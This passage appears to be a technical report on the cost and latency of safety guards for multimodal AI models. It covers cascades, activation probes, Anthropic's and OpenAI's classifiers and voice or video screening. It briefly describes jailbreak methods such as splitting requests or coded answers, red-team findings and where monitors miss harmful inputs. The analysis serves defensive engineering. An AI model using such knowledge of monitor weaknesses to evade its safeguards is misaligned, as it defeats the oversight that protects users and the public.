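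| SafeVision, label only, image | H100 | 65 ms | 18 |
| SafeVision, with explanation, image | H100 | 313 ms | 87 |
| ResponseGuard, text and image | RTX A6000 | 156 ms | 43 |
| Reasoning guard in the ResponseGuard study | RTX A6000 | 10.12 s | 2,800 |
| Protect, label only, image | Not stated for this test | 109 ms (mean) | 30 |
| Protect, label only, audio | Not stated for this test | 145 ms (mean) | 40 |
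| AudioGuard, audio | RTX A6000 | 1.423 s | 395 |

An hour on an H100 costs several times as much as an hour on an RTX 4090, so the hours aren't equivalent. Hardware and software can also affect speed more than the guard's size does. The 7-billion-parameter LlavaGuard took 4.1 seconds per image on an RTX 4090 in the KidsNanny test, while a 34-billion-parameter version took 2.2 seconds on an H100 in the SafeVision test.

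Most of these figures probably overstate what a busy service would pay. Panchal and colleagues had the card process one image at a time (a batch size of one), whereas a production server can process many inputs together and share the work of reading the model from memory. The batch size also helps explain why Protect took only 1.6 times as long on an image as on text. A single short text leaves most of the processor idle, so it takes longer than its token count would suggest. On a busy server, processing time depends more on the number of tokens.

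The accuracy figures are also hard to compare, because the studies tested for different harms. *SelfGuard* (2026) reports 58 ms per item on the same model of card as KidsNanny, but it detects attempts to trick the served model, while KidsNanny detects sexual images. Scores can differ even for the same guard and the same category of harm. Panchal and colleagues measured an F1 score of 76.7 for ShieldGemma 2 on UnsafeBench's sexual images, while its developers had reported 64.2.

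A guard can also score higher on a test if it was trained on examples from the same datasets. GuardReasoner-Omni's F1 score on image prompts was about 92, but four of the five image datasets in that test also supplied some of its training examples. Its lead over ResponseGuard, which scored 66 and 82 on its two image sets, may partly reflect that overlap. A company choosing between guards should run them on its own hardware, with a sample of its own traffic.

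### Labels, policies, storage and reviewers

A company that trains its own guard needs labelled examples for each modality and each harm. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) started with more than 200 million photographs, added synthetic images, and ended with 1.5 million labelled examples based on 746,895 images. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about seven years of full-time work to label them all. *SafeAtlas-VL* used AI models instead, and people checked 4,500 of the examples and found 94.3 percent correct. The models' labels for requests and answers often differed, so a company that used only one model would end up with that model's mistakes in its training data.

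Even a large dataset can have few examples of a particular harm. SafeVision's training set has 524,875 images, of which 324,322 are sexual and only 250 show self-harm. A company that mainly needs to detect self-harm would probably have to collect and label more images itself.

Labelled audio is even scarcer. A single model that judges everything in a recording needs audio labelled for the sounds, the speaker and the words together, which Kang and colleagues say is expensive and hard to collect at scale. If a company uses a separate model to check the transcript, it can train that model on ordinary text. Kang and colleagues' transcript checker improved in all 17 languages tested after training on English labels alone, so a company may not need to label data in every language it serves.

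Reasoning guards need more preparation than label-only ones. Zhu and colleagues had much larger models write out the reasoning for their 181,000 training examples, then put it through three rounds of automated checking and revision. Na trained only on the labels from an existing public dataset and discarded its reasoning.

Someone also has to write the policy. SafeVision's default policy puts alcohol and cigarettes in the same category as weapons, so a restaurant app that adopted it unchanged would flag photos of wine. SafeVision can apply new definitions without retraining, which saves on labelling, but a longer policy adds tokens to every check. At DeepInfra's price, every 100 extra tokens cost $18 per million checks.

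Storage is cheap by comparison. A million 1 MB photos take up a terabyte, which costs roughly $20 a month at typical cloud prices. The bigger burden is protecting users' private photos and recordings, and deleting them on time.

Human review can cost far more than the computation. Suppose a guard checks a million harmless images with a false positive rate of 5 percent, and reviewers spend 30 seconds on each of the 50,000 false alarms. The review takes 417 hours and costs about $8,300 at $20 an hour, compared with $270 for the image tokens. Xu and colleagues point out that disturbing images can harm reviewers' mental health.

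A slower guard can therefore save money if it raises fewer false alarms. KidsNanny's full pipeline raised 7.5 percent fewer than its first stage alone. If that held for the million images, reviewers would have 3,750 fewer false alarms to examine, saving 31 hours. The extra computation would take about 30 hours on an RTX 4090, and that time costs far less than 31 hours of a reviewer's time. The saving is uncertain because the 7.5 percent comes from a difference of only ten images.

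## Cutting the cost with staged checks and the model's own activations

A company can use *staged screening*, or a cascade, to avoid running its most accurate guard on every input. It runs a check that needs little compute on everything, and one that needs more only on the inputs that the first check flags. The first check can be a small classifier or, if the company serves its own model, an activation probe.

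### The arithmetic of two stages

The average cost of a staged check is

$$\bar{C} = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

where $c_1$ is the cost of the first check, $c_2$ the cost of the second, and $e$ the share of inputs that the first check escalates to the second. In the earlier example, Llama Guard 4 and its policy cost $396 per million images. A small image classifier like KidsNanny's first stage might cost $2 per million. If it escalated 10 percent of the images, the total would be about $42 per million.

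Staging saves money only if $e$ is below $1 - c_1/c_2$. If the first check costs a third as much as the second, the saving disappears once two-thirds of traffic goes on to the second check.

The two stages need different thresholds. A false alarm at the first stage costs one extra check, and the second stage can clear it. A miss is final, because the second check never runs on that input. Take 100,000 inputs, 100 of them harmful, and some invented error rates:

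| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 100 | 99,900 |
| First check flags | 98 | 9,990 |
| Both checks flag | 93 | 100 |

The first check flags 10 percent of harmless inputs, which would be far too many if it blocked users directly. Together the two checks block only 0.1 percent of harmless inputs. But if the first check caught only 70 of the harmful inputs, the system could catch at most 70, however good the second check was. A company should therefore lower the first check's threshold until nearly all its known harmful examples reach the second check, as long as it can afford the extra checks.

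The first check also has to detect every type of harm that the second one covers. If the first check were a nudity detector, most pictures of weapons would never reach the second.

### Anthropic's move to two stages

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for a staged system. Its Constitutional Classifiers are guard models that screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers are mainly meant to stop *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get past a model's safety training. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model they guard may help with.

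The first version of Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent but added 23.7 percent to computing costs. It also refused 0.38 percent of production traffic.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could still split a request into harmless-looking pieces, or have the model answer in coded language that made no sense without the prompt. They tried three new designs and paid outside testers to attack them. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

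| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The *exchange classifier* judges the answer together with the prompt, which makes coded language easier to recognise. It used 50 percent more compute than the old pair of classifiers because a larger model checked the answers.

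To cut the cost, Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier about a third the size of the main one in front of it. They set the main classifier's threshold so that on its own it would flag 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from earlier attack testing. The first classifier then sent about 10 percent of traffic to the main one.

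If the second check costs 1 unit, the formula gives an average of 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.433 units. The first stage accounts for 77 percent of that, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report. Even a free second stage would have saved only another 23 percent, so any larger saving had to come from a cheaper first stage.

The two-stage system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, but staging explains only part of the difference. The updated second-stage classifier alone cut the cost threefold, which leaves a factor of 1.8 from staging. The formula predicts 2.3, so either staging saved less than predicted or the published figures are rough.

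### How the probe works

As the served model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called *activations*. Normally the model uses them to choose the next token and then discards them. Cunningham and colleagues join the lists from all layers into one long list $\psi_t$ for token $t$. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$z_t = w^\top \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t)$$

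Here $w$ holds the weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the score $z_t$ into a probability of harm between 0 and 1.

A single flag can stop an answer, so one odd token could block a harmless conversation. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the score over the last $M$ tokens:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

The smoothing window is $M = 16$ tokens. Suppose one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −4. Without smoothing, the probe would give a probability of harm above 99.9 percent. With smoothing, the average score is −3.25, which corresponds to about 4 percent. Much longer windows made the probe less accurate. In live use, the probe instead keeps a running average that gives older tokens less weight, because this requires storing only one number.

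Training is also difficult because the labels apply to whole conversations, and a harmful conversation can begin harmlessly. If the training penalised errors on every token equally, the probe would learn to give harmless openings high scores. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's error in proportion to $\exp(\bar{z}_t)$, so tokens with high scores count most. The probe then receives only a small penalty for giving the opening of a harmful conversation a low score, but a large one for a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation.

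The probe takes about 377,000 operations per token on a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack testing, the probe did almost as well as the full-size classifier. It also raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions, which is tolerable in a first stage. The probe's errors overlapped less with the full-size classifier's than the two ordinary classifiers' errors overlapped with each other. The final system therefore doesn't discard the probe's score after escalation. It combines the two:

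$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Anthropic ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic for a month from December 1, 2025, and the probe escalated about 5.5 percent of it. With a first stage that uses almost no compute, the formula gives 0.055 units per check, 7.9 times less than the two-stage version's 0.433. This agrees with the roughly eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. The saving was over 40-fold compared with the exchange classifier.

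Anthropic puts the added cost at roughly 1 percent of the cost of serving Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher for a model that is cheaper to serve, because the second-stage classifier would still cost the same.

The final system flagged 0.05 percent of traffic, which Anthropic compares with the original system's 0.38 percent. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the original design for comparison, it refused only 0.073 percent, so staging and probes account for little of the improvement. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two-stage version.

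The evidence on security is also weaker than the table suggests. At the older design's rate, testers would have found about four high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries. They found one, which is encouraging but could be luck, and the test questions and rewards had also changed. Experts outside the paid programme found attacks on the two-stage version that worked across many questions.

We can't answer the question for images from these results. Cunningham and colleagues don't mention image, audio or document inputs in their paper. The production traffic may well have included some photos, but the paper gives no separate figures for them.

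### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI also uses staged checks, but its first stage identifies the topic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models from July 2026: Sol, the cheaper Terra, and Luna, the cheapest. On all three, a fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model reasons about which type of threat, if any, the answer falls under, and blocks high-risk answers.

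A student's question about viruses can therefore reach the second stage even if nothing about it is suspicious. Topic is probably easier to recognise than intent, which helps the first stage avoid misses. But screening by topic also sends a larger share of traffic to the second stage, especially in a coding product where many ordinary requests touch on security. OpenAI doesn't publish that share or the cost of the system.

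Sol and Terra also have activation classifiers, which OpenAI trains separately for each model. These run alongside the ordinary topic classifiers, and a conversation goes to the second stage if any classifier flags it. For higher-risk uses, activation classifiers can also pause an answer while a further check runs.

OpenAI reports the recall of the two-tier system on a set of difficult examples:

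| Domain | Overall | Prompts | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 94.8% | 87.7% | 89.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 80.6% | 74.9% | 79.8% |

If "overall" means that the system flagged either the prompt or the answer, the two checks tend to miss the same cases. If their errors were independent, together they would flag 98.7 percent of cases in biology and 94.9 percent in cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, checking the prompt as well as the answer seems to add less than one percentage point.

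The examples include borderline conversations from real traffic, cases from OpenAI's investigators and synthetic ones, so recall could be higher on ordinary misuse. It could be much lower against a determined attacker. In every round of testing, the UK's AI Security Institute found jailbreaks that worked across many cybersecurity requests, often within hours, though its testers knew more about the safeguards than a real attacker would. OpenAI worked to fix the specific attacks, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones. The card gives no false positive rate with the recall figures, so they are hard to compare with Anthropic's.

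The card also doesn't give recall by modality. Its image tests cover hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content, and they measure whether the model's answers are safe, not what the monitor catches, so they can't show how well the system would handle a photographed biology question.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the same two tiers and continued use of activation classifiers. GPT-6 Sol and Luna inherit the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. For Astra, OpenAI also added a separate monitor for unauthorised actions by the model itself. This monitor has a "significant compute cost" and covers nearly all work in which Astra uses tools, so some monitoring still takes substantial compute even though the first-stage checks take little.

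Tests of the next version showed why a check outside the model can be worth having. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio tested an early variant with the system-level biology classifiers turned off. That variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused them, and OpenAI later supplied a version that refused even without the classifiers.

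### Whether the saving carries over to images

A probe seems to save the most money on images, because the served model has to encode a photo anyway and a separate guard has to encode it again. For a photo of 1,500 tokens, Llama Guard 4 needs about 36 trillion operations, and a probe of the size described above needs less than a billion. If 5.5 percent of photos went on to a guard that costs $396 per million photos, the second stage would cost about $22 per million photos uploaded.

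*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The probe added 0.234 ms per request. Running the model a second time with safety instructions took 95.82 ms, or 45.27 ms if the second run reused the stored image computations.

The harder problem is whether a probe can judge a photo in light of the request. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a photo of spoiled food. Asking how to serve the food is dangerous, but asking for a description of it is harmless, as is asking how to serve fresh food.

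The tokens a probe reads determine what it can judge. Qwen3-VL-8B and the second model in the study, SmolVLM2-2.2B, usually receive the image before the text, and a token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones. When Zhang and colleagues changed the request, the activations at the image tokens didn't change. A probe on those tokens can judge only the photo, so it needs activations from the end of the prompt to take the request into account.

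Good scores on existing tests don't show whether a probe uses both modalities. Zhang and colleagues examined five public benchmarks for this kind of situation and found that each allowed a shortcut through one modality. In MSSBench, all 578 photos appeared with several requests, but each photo kept the same label throughout. In another benchmark, simple colour statistics perfectly separated harmful cases from harmless ones.

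They first tried to remove the image shortcut by pairing each of 198 photos with one harmful and one harmless request, so that the photo alone gave no information about the label. But the wording of the requests still revealed the label. On Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe that received a blank grey image in place of the photo scored 0.9645, against 0.9390 for the probe that received both the photo and the request. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

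Their final test crossed two scenes with two kinds of request, so that only one combination in four was harmful:

| | Request to describe the scene | Request for help with an action |
|---|---|---|
| Safe scene | Harmless | Harmless |
| Hazardous scene | Harmless | Harmful |

A probe succeeds on a group if it gives the harmful combination the highest score. A rule that uses only the photo can't separate the two requests about the hazardous scene, and a rule that uses only the text can't separate the two scenes. Either can therefore succeed at most half the time. Across 600 such groups, the results were:

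| Activations the probe used | Qwen3-VL-8B | SmolVLM2-2.2B |
|---|---|---|
| Photo and request together, intermediate layer | 95.8% | 93.0% |
| Photo and request processed separately, then joined | 93.0% | 85.9% |
| Photo and request together, final layer | 83.1% | 55.6% |

So the activations contain information about both the scene and the request, and it is easier to read from an intermediate layer than from the last one. But the second row shows that the model hardly needs to relate the photo to the request, because a probe can pass by adding together two scores, one for how hazardous the scene is and one for whether the user wants to act.

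Such a sum would fail on more specific combinations. Suppose users send a photo of peanut butter or milk and ask how to serve it to a child with a nut allergy or a milk allergy. Peanut butter is dangerous only with the nut allergy, and milk only with the milk allergy. The sum would have to score the nut-allergy request higher than the milk-allergy request to rank the peanut butter cases correctly, but lower to rank the milk cases correctly. Zhang and colleagues didn't test cases of this kind, which are closer to the question about drain cleaner and bleach.

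The probes also didn't work well as practical screens. For this test, Zhang and colleagues used probes on the image tokens and set thresholds for a false positive rate of about 5 percent. On photos that hadn't appeared in training, the Qwen3-VL-8B probe caught 41 percent of harmful cases in one benchmark and 30 percent in another. The slower second run of the model caught 53 and 56 percent. On the smaller SmolVLM2, the probe did better than the second run but still caught only 35 and 40 percent.

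The 30 percent rose to 88 percent when the same photos could appear in both training and test data. A company that tests a probe on its own traffic should therefore put all requests about one photo in either the training data or the test data, not both.

Probes trained on one benchmark were close to useless on the other. With thresholds adjusted to keep false positives near 5 percent, they caught on average only 6 to 14 percent of harmful cases, while flagging cases at random would have caught about 5 percent. Moving the threshold can't fix this, because the probes no longer rank harmful cases above harmless ones.

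On SmolVLM2, requiring the second run to confirm the probe's flags eliminated false positives but cut the already weak recall from 35 to 4 percent on one benchmark and from 40 to 17 percent on the other. Using the second run instead to check everything the probe hadn't flagged meant escalating over 90 percent of cases, which removed most of the saving.

These results probably understate what a well-resourced developer could achieve. The two benchmarks have only 1,200 and 1,788 examples, and Zhang and colleagues trained on about 60 percent of them. Anthropic's probe had a much narrower task and training data built for that task. The low cost carries over to images, but these studies don't show that Anthropic's accuracy does. A developer would have to collect photos with varied requests and train for the harms it cares about.

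### What a probe depends on

A company that uses Claude through a cloud host normally can't use a probe, because it has no access to the model's activations. It can still build a cascade from separate classifiers, but it has to pay for a first stage that encodes every image again.

Developers also have to retrain the probe for every new served model, because the same pattern of activations can mean something different in another model. They can reuse the labelled examples, and the training takes little compute. But a developer that changes models every few months has to test the probe and set its threshold each time, and any delay either holds up the launch or leaves the new model without its first-stage check.

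The probe may also miss what the served model misses. If resizing makes the small print in a scan illegible, the activations won't contain the words. This matters little when the danger is in the model's answer, since the model can't follow instructions it couldn't read. It matters more when the image itself is illegal, or when the model extracts the content but its activations don't distinguish it from something harmless.

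Anthropic argues that attackers find it harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its answers. Cunningham and colleagues also found limited overlap between the errors of a probe and those of a separate classifier, which suggests that the two complement each other. But in a cascade, the classifier can only correct the probe on inputs that the probe escalates. OpenAI lets any first-stage classifier escalate a conversation, so an ordinary classifier can catch what the activation classifier misses. To protect photos in the same way, the ordinary classifier would have to accept images, and the company would again pay to encode every photo twice.

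## Latency budgets in chat, voice and live video

Staged screening makes the average check faster and cheaper, but an input that goes to the second check has to wait for both. Suppose the first check takes 12 ms on every photo and the second takes one second on the 10 percent that the first one flags. The average is 112 ms, but nine in ten photos take 12 ms and the rest take 1,012 ms, even though a flagged photo is probably harmless.

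Whether that second matters depends on the product's *latency budget*, the delay it can add before users find it too slow.

### Averages and slow requests

Engineers often set a latency budget for the 95th percentile, the time within which 95 percent of requests finish. Users notice the slow requests most. If delays are independent, someone who sends 20 messages has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one response from the slowest 5 percent.

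Protect, the guard from Avinash and colleagues, took more than 321 ms on the slowest 5 percent of recordings, three times the median. A company that runs it for all four harm categories at once has to wait for the slowest of the four checks. If the four times were independent, 19 percent of recordings would take more than 321 ms. The times are probably correlated, since a long recording is slow in every category, so the real figure should be between 5 and 19 percent.

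Some ways of cutting costs add latency. A server that collects inputs for 50 ms and processes them as a batch uses its processor more efficiently, but the first input in each batch waits the full 50 ms.

A company can limit the wait with a timeout, but then it needs a rule for inputs without a verdict. If 5 percent of inputs time out and the company lets them through, it loses more coverage than if it had skipped a random 5 percent, because long recordings and large files are the most likely to time out. If it rejects them, it turns away ordinary users with long recordings. Even a company without a timeout needs such a rule if it uses OpenAI's moderation model, because OpenAI can return an error instead of scores.

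### Three ways to time a check

Let $g$ be the time the guard takes and $T$ the *time to first token*, the wait between sending a message and seeing the first word of the answer. If the guard has to finish before the served model starts, the user waits $g + T$, so the check adds its full time:

$$\text{added delay} = g$$

The company can instead send the input to the guard and the served model at the same moment, and hold back the answer until the guard has finished. The two waits then overlap:

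$$\text{added delay} = \max(0,\; g - T)$$

A check can also run while the answer streams. The product holds each piece of the answer until the guard has judged it. If a piece has $b$ tokens and the model generates $r$ tokens per second, the first words appear later by

$$\text{added delay} = \frac{b}{r} + g$$

Alternatively, the product can show the text immediately and cut the answer off if the guard flags it. This adds no delay, but about $b + rg$ tokens can reach the screen before the guard's first verdict.

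Suppose a user of a chat product sends a photo with a question. The first word normally appears after 800 ms, the model generates 50 tokens per second, and each piece is 25 tokens long, about one sentence. The table compares an image guard that takes 120 ms with one that takes a second.

| Arrangement | 120 ms guard | 1-second guard |
|---|---|---|
| Check before the model starts | 120 ms added | 1,000 ms added |
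| Check alongside the model | Nothing added | 200 ms added |
| Check during streaming, text held back | 620 ms added | 1,500 ms added |
| Check during streaming, text shown at once | Nothing added, up to 31 tokens visible | Nothing added, up to 75 tokens visible |

Running the check alongside the model is usually the best choice for inputs. The faster guard then adds no delay, and it could take more than six times as long as usual before anyone noticed one. The company wastes some computation answering inputs it then blocks, but the waste is small if it blocks one in a thousand.

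There are two exceptions. If the served model can take actions, such as sending an email, the product has to hold those actions back too, because blocking the answer can't undo an email that has already been sent. A company may also not want its model to process a known illegal image at all, which requires checking images before the model receives them. Hash matching is fast enough for that.

Checking during streaming is slower because the guard can't start until there is text to check, so it makes most sense for photos whose purpose becomes clear only in the answer.

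The guard also has to check text as fast as the model writes it. The 1-second guard receives a new piece every half second, so if it checks one piece at a time, it falls further behind with each one. After ten pieces, the last verdict arrives 5.5 seconds after the model has finished writing. To avoid this, the company can run two checks at once, or use pieces of 50 tokens and delay the first words by two seconds.

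### A head start for the guard

A photo often arrives before the question. If the product uploads the photo as soon as the user attaches it, the guard can work while the user types. Let $h$ be this head start, the time between the moment the guard has everything it needs and the moment the user sends the message. For a check alongside the model, the formula becomes

$$\text{added delay} = \max(0,\; g - h - T)$$

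The guard runs while the user types a question. If typing takes five seconds, the 1-second guard adds no delay, and even a five-second guard would add none.

This works only for harm visible in the photo alone. The guard can't judge the drain cleaner together with the question about bleach until it has the question, so $h$ is zero for that check. A company could check each photo for sexual content and violence on upload, then run a second, faster check on the photo and question together once the user presses send.

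### Stopping an answer that has begun

Na also tested the label-only ResponseGuard on streamed answers. The guard checked the answer so far, along with the request and any image, at the end of each sentence. A check with an image takes about 156 ms. The model in the example above needs half a second to write a sentence, so this guard can keep up, but a reasoning guard that takes ten seconds can't.

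ResponseGuard stopped 95 percent of harmful answers before they finished and withheld 87.7 percent of the harmful text. The median stop came 7 percent of the way into the answer, usually within the first sentence or two. But it also interrupted 28.5 percent of harmless answers, which would make a product unusable.

False interruptions arise partly because the guard checks every sentence. If its errors were independent, a guard that wrongly flagged 3.3 percent of sentences would interrupt 28.5 percent of ten-sentence answers. Na chose a threshold for early interception, and a higher one would interrupt fewer harmless answers. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.56 barely changed the share of harmful answers caught (94.3 percent), but Na doesn't report the rate of false interruptions at 0.56.

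A system can pause a flagged answer for a second check instead of ending it. According to OpenAI, the activation classifiers in GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra pause the stream when the model's internal signals suggest that harmful content may be coming. A separate check then examines the content, and the stream either resumes or ends. If classifiers flagged 5.5 percent of answers, the share that Anthropic's probe escalates, and the second check took one second, most answers would have no pause and the average added delay would be 55 ms. OpenAI doesn't publish the share of answers it pauses or the length of the pauses.

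OpenAI's free moderation scores arrive only after the answer is complete, so a developer can't use them to pause a stream. This includes the scores on the user's input, even though they don't depend on the answer. A 500-token answer takes ten seconds at 50 tokens per second, so a developer who blocked on these scores would make the user wait almost eleven seconds for the first word instead of 0.8. It is better to send the photo and question to the separate moderation endpoint while the served model is working, and keep the scores that come with the answer for logging and review.

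### Conversation by voice

People expect much faster replies in spoken conversation than in text chat. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers et al., 2009) reports an average gap of about 200 ms before answers to yes-or-no questions across ten languages. The averages for individual languages ranged from almost zero in Japanese to nearly half a second in Danish. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, it said the model responded to speech in 232 ms at best and 320 ms on average, which is close to the human range.

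Many later models have been slower, partly because they reason before they speak. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that GPT-Realtime-2 took 1.12 seconds to produce audio at its lowest reasoning setting and 2.33 seconds at a high one. The article calls this generally slow for live conversation, which benefits from delays below 500 ms. Google's Gemini 4 Live, released on December 2, 2026, starts speaking after 0.39 seconds, according to AlternativeTo's *Google launches Gemini 4 Live with faster voice, translation, and visual capabilities* (2026). Its predecessor, Gemini 3.8 Live, then less than three months old (McNeal, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live, cutting voice response times*), took more than a second.

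A faster voice model leaves less time to run a check without delaying the reply. The table uses the median time for Protect and the average time for AudioGuard, the guard from Kang and colleagues that took 1.423 seconds per recording. Both run alongside the voice model and start when the user stops speaking.

| Voice model | Time to first audio | Added by Protect | Added by AudioGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
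| Gemini 4 Live | 0.39 s | Nothing | 1.03 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2, lowest setting | 1.12 s | Nothing | 0.30 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2, high setting | 2.33 s | Nothing | Nothing |

With Gemini 3.8 Live, AudioGuard would have added at most about 0.4 seconds. A company that switched to the new model and kept its guard would lose most of the improvement. AudioGuard would run faster on a better processor than the A6000 that Kang and colleagues used, but it would need to be almost four times as fast to add no delay. Protect screens 95 percent of recordings within 321 ms, so most should fit within the latency budget even with Gemini 4 Live, if the guard runs near the voice model and doesn't have to queue.

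The company could also fill the delay with speech. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) describes "preambles" for GPT-Realtime-2, short phrases such as "let me check that" before the main reply. A phrase lasting a second and a half would cover AudioGuard's whole check. Users would probably tire of hearing one before every reply, so preambles suit requests that already need a slow step, such as a database search.

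#### Judging speech before it ends

An audio check can't finish before the speaker has said enough to judge. Someone who says "How do I kill" may be about to add "a frozen program on my laptop". The guard's head start, $h$, is the time between the decisive words and the end of the speech. It is zero when those words come last, but with three seconds, even AudioGuard could finish before the user stops talking. Because the decisive words could come at any point, the guard has to check the speech repeatedly as it arrives to use this head start.

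Suppose a company splits a 30-second voice message into 15 two-second chunks and checks each as it arrives. When the speaker stops, only the last chunk is left to check. The guard can also flag a scream or a gunshot within a few seconds instead of after half a minute. But each chunk has little context. A question about how to kill a frozen program might be split after "How do I kill", and a harmful request can look harmless when split. Checking more chunks also creates more chances for a false alarm. With a false positive rate of 1 percent per chunk and independent errors, the guard would flag 14 percent of harmless 30-second messages.

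The guard could get more context by judging everything said so far each time a new chunk arrives. For a 30-second message, it would then process 240 seconds of audio, eight times as much, unless it reused stored computations. Transcripts use so many fewer tokens than audio that judging the growing transcript 15 times takes slightly fewer tokens than judging the full audio once. The sound classifier can check each chunk separately, because recognizing a scream takes less context than understanding a sentence.

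This works only if the transcript arrives early enough. In OpenAI's live voice interface, the Realtime API, the built-in transcription starts only when the user's turn is complete. It runs on a separate model, and OpenAI warns that the transcript may arrive before or after the reply and can differ from the voice model's interpretation of the audio. A developer who needs the transcript sooner has to use streaming transcription. GPT-Realtime-Whisper transcribes while the person speaks, at $0.017 per minute. That is $17,000 per million minutes, nearly 50 times the earlier estimate of $350 for an audio guard's tokens.

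#### What the live interfaces allow

By default, OpenAI's Realtime API detects when the user has stopped talking and replies automatically. OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* explains that developers can keep this detection but turn off the automatic reply, then trigger the reply themselves after checking the input. OpenAI recommends this to developers who will accept "a bit more latency" in return for control over inputs. LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* describes a gateway that works this way, checking the transcript of each turn before the model responds, so the user waits for both the transcription and the text check.

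A developer can recover some of that time with a push-to-talk button. Automatic detection needs a short silence to confirm that the user has finished, but releasing a button ends the turn at once. If the silence would have lasted 400 ms, the developer can use that time for a check without slowing the conversation.

Checking the reply is easier in voice than in text, because people hear words more slowly than a model generates them. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* describes output checks that run on the transcript of the model's speech, every 100 characters by default, and cut the speech off if they find a violation. A hundred characters is about 25 tokens, so at 50 tokens per second the first check could start after half a second. At a normal speaking rate of 150 words a minute, a 120 ms guard would stop the speech after one or two words, and a 1-second guard after about four. In the chat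 example, 31 and 75 tokens appear on the screen before the same guards finish.

These checks examine only what the model says, and the developer has to supply them. OpenAI also runs its own classifiers over Realtime sessions and can halt a conversation that violates its content rules, though it doesn't say how quickly. Google Cloud's Model Armor doesn't accept audio, so developers can't send it Gemini 4 Live audio.

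Some newer voice models don't take turns. GPT-Live-1, which OpenAI released to developers in September 2026, can listen and speak at the same time, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. With such a model there may be no clear moment to hold the reply, so a check has to work in chunks and interrupt the speech when it finds a problem.

### Live video

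For live video, the budget applies to each frame. At $f$ frames per second, a new frame arrives every $1/f$ seconds, which is 33 ms at 30 frames per second. A slower guard can still check every frame if the company runs enough copies of it. On average, the number of copies at work is

$$n = f g$$

| Frames checked per second | Time between frames | Copies of a 120 ms guard | Copies of a 1-second guard |
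|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 33 ms | 3.6 | 30 |
| 1 | 1 s | 0.12 | 1 |

These figures are per user. At 30 frames per second, the 1-second guard would need 30 copies to screen one person's camera, which would be too expensive for any ordinary product. At one frame per second, one copy of the 120 ms guard can serve about eight people. The guard only needs to check frames that the served model receives, and a company can choose to check fewer.

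Running more copies of the guard doesn't make any single verdict faster. If something harmful appears just after a checked frame, the guard flags it up to $1/f + g$ seconds later, where $f$ is the number of frames checked per second and $g$ is the guard's time per verdict in seconds. At one frame per second, that is 1.12 seconds for the faster guard and 2 seconds for the slower one.

This delay matters less if the model speaks only when asked. By the time someone points a camera at a bottle and finishes asking about it, the guard has already screened all but the latest frames. As with a photo in chat, this early screening covers only what is harmful in the picture itself. The guard can't screen the frame together with the question until the question has been asked.

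Developers can do the same with still images in a voice session. OpenAI's Realtime API accepts images and has a setting that adds an image without triggering a reply, so a guard can check it while the user is still speaking. But the served model may not always wait for a question. *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026) lists "proactive video" among the new features. If this means the model can comment on video unprompted, a product would have to check the latest frames before each comment, or be ready to interrupt it.

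### Where latency rules a check out

A common reason for screening only text is that checks on other inputs take too long. A check that runs alongside the model adds no delay if it takes at most $h + T$, by the formula with the head start. The table gives this limit for several products, using the reported figures for voice and plausible assumptions for the rest.

| Product | Head start | Time to first output | Slowest guard that adds no delay |
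|---|---|---|---|
| Voice, Gemini 4 Live | None | 0.39 s | 0.39 s |
| Chat, photo judged with the question | None | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
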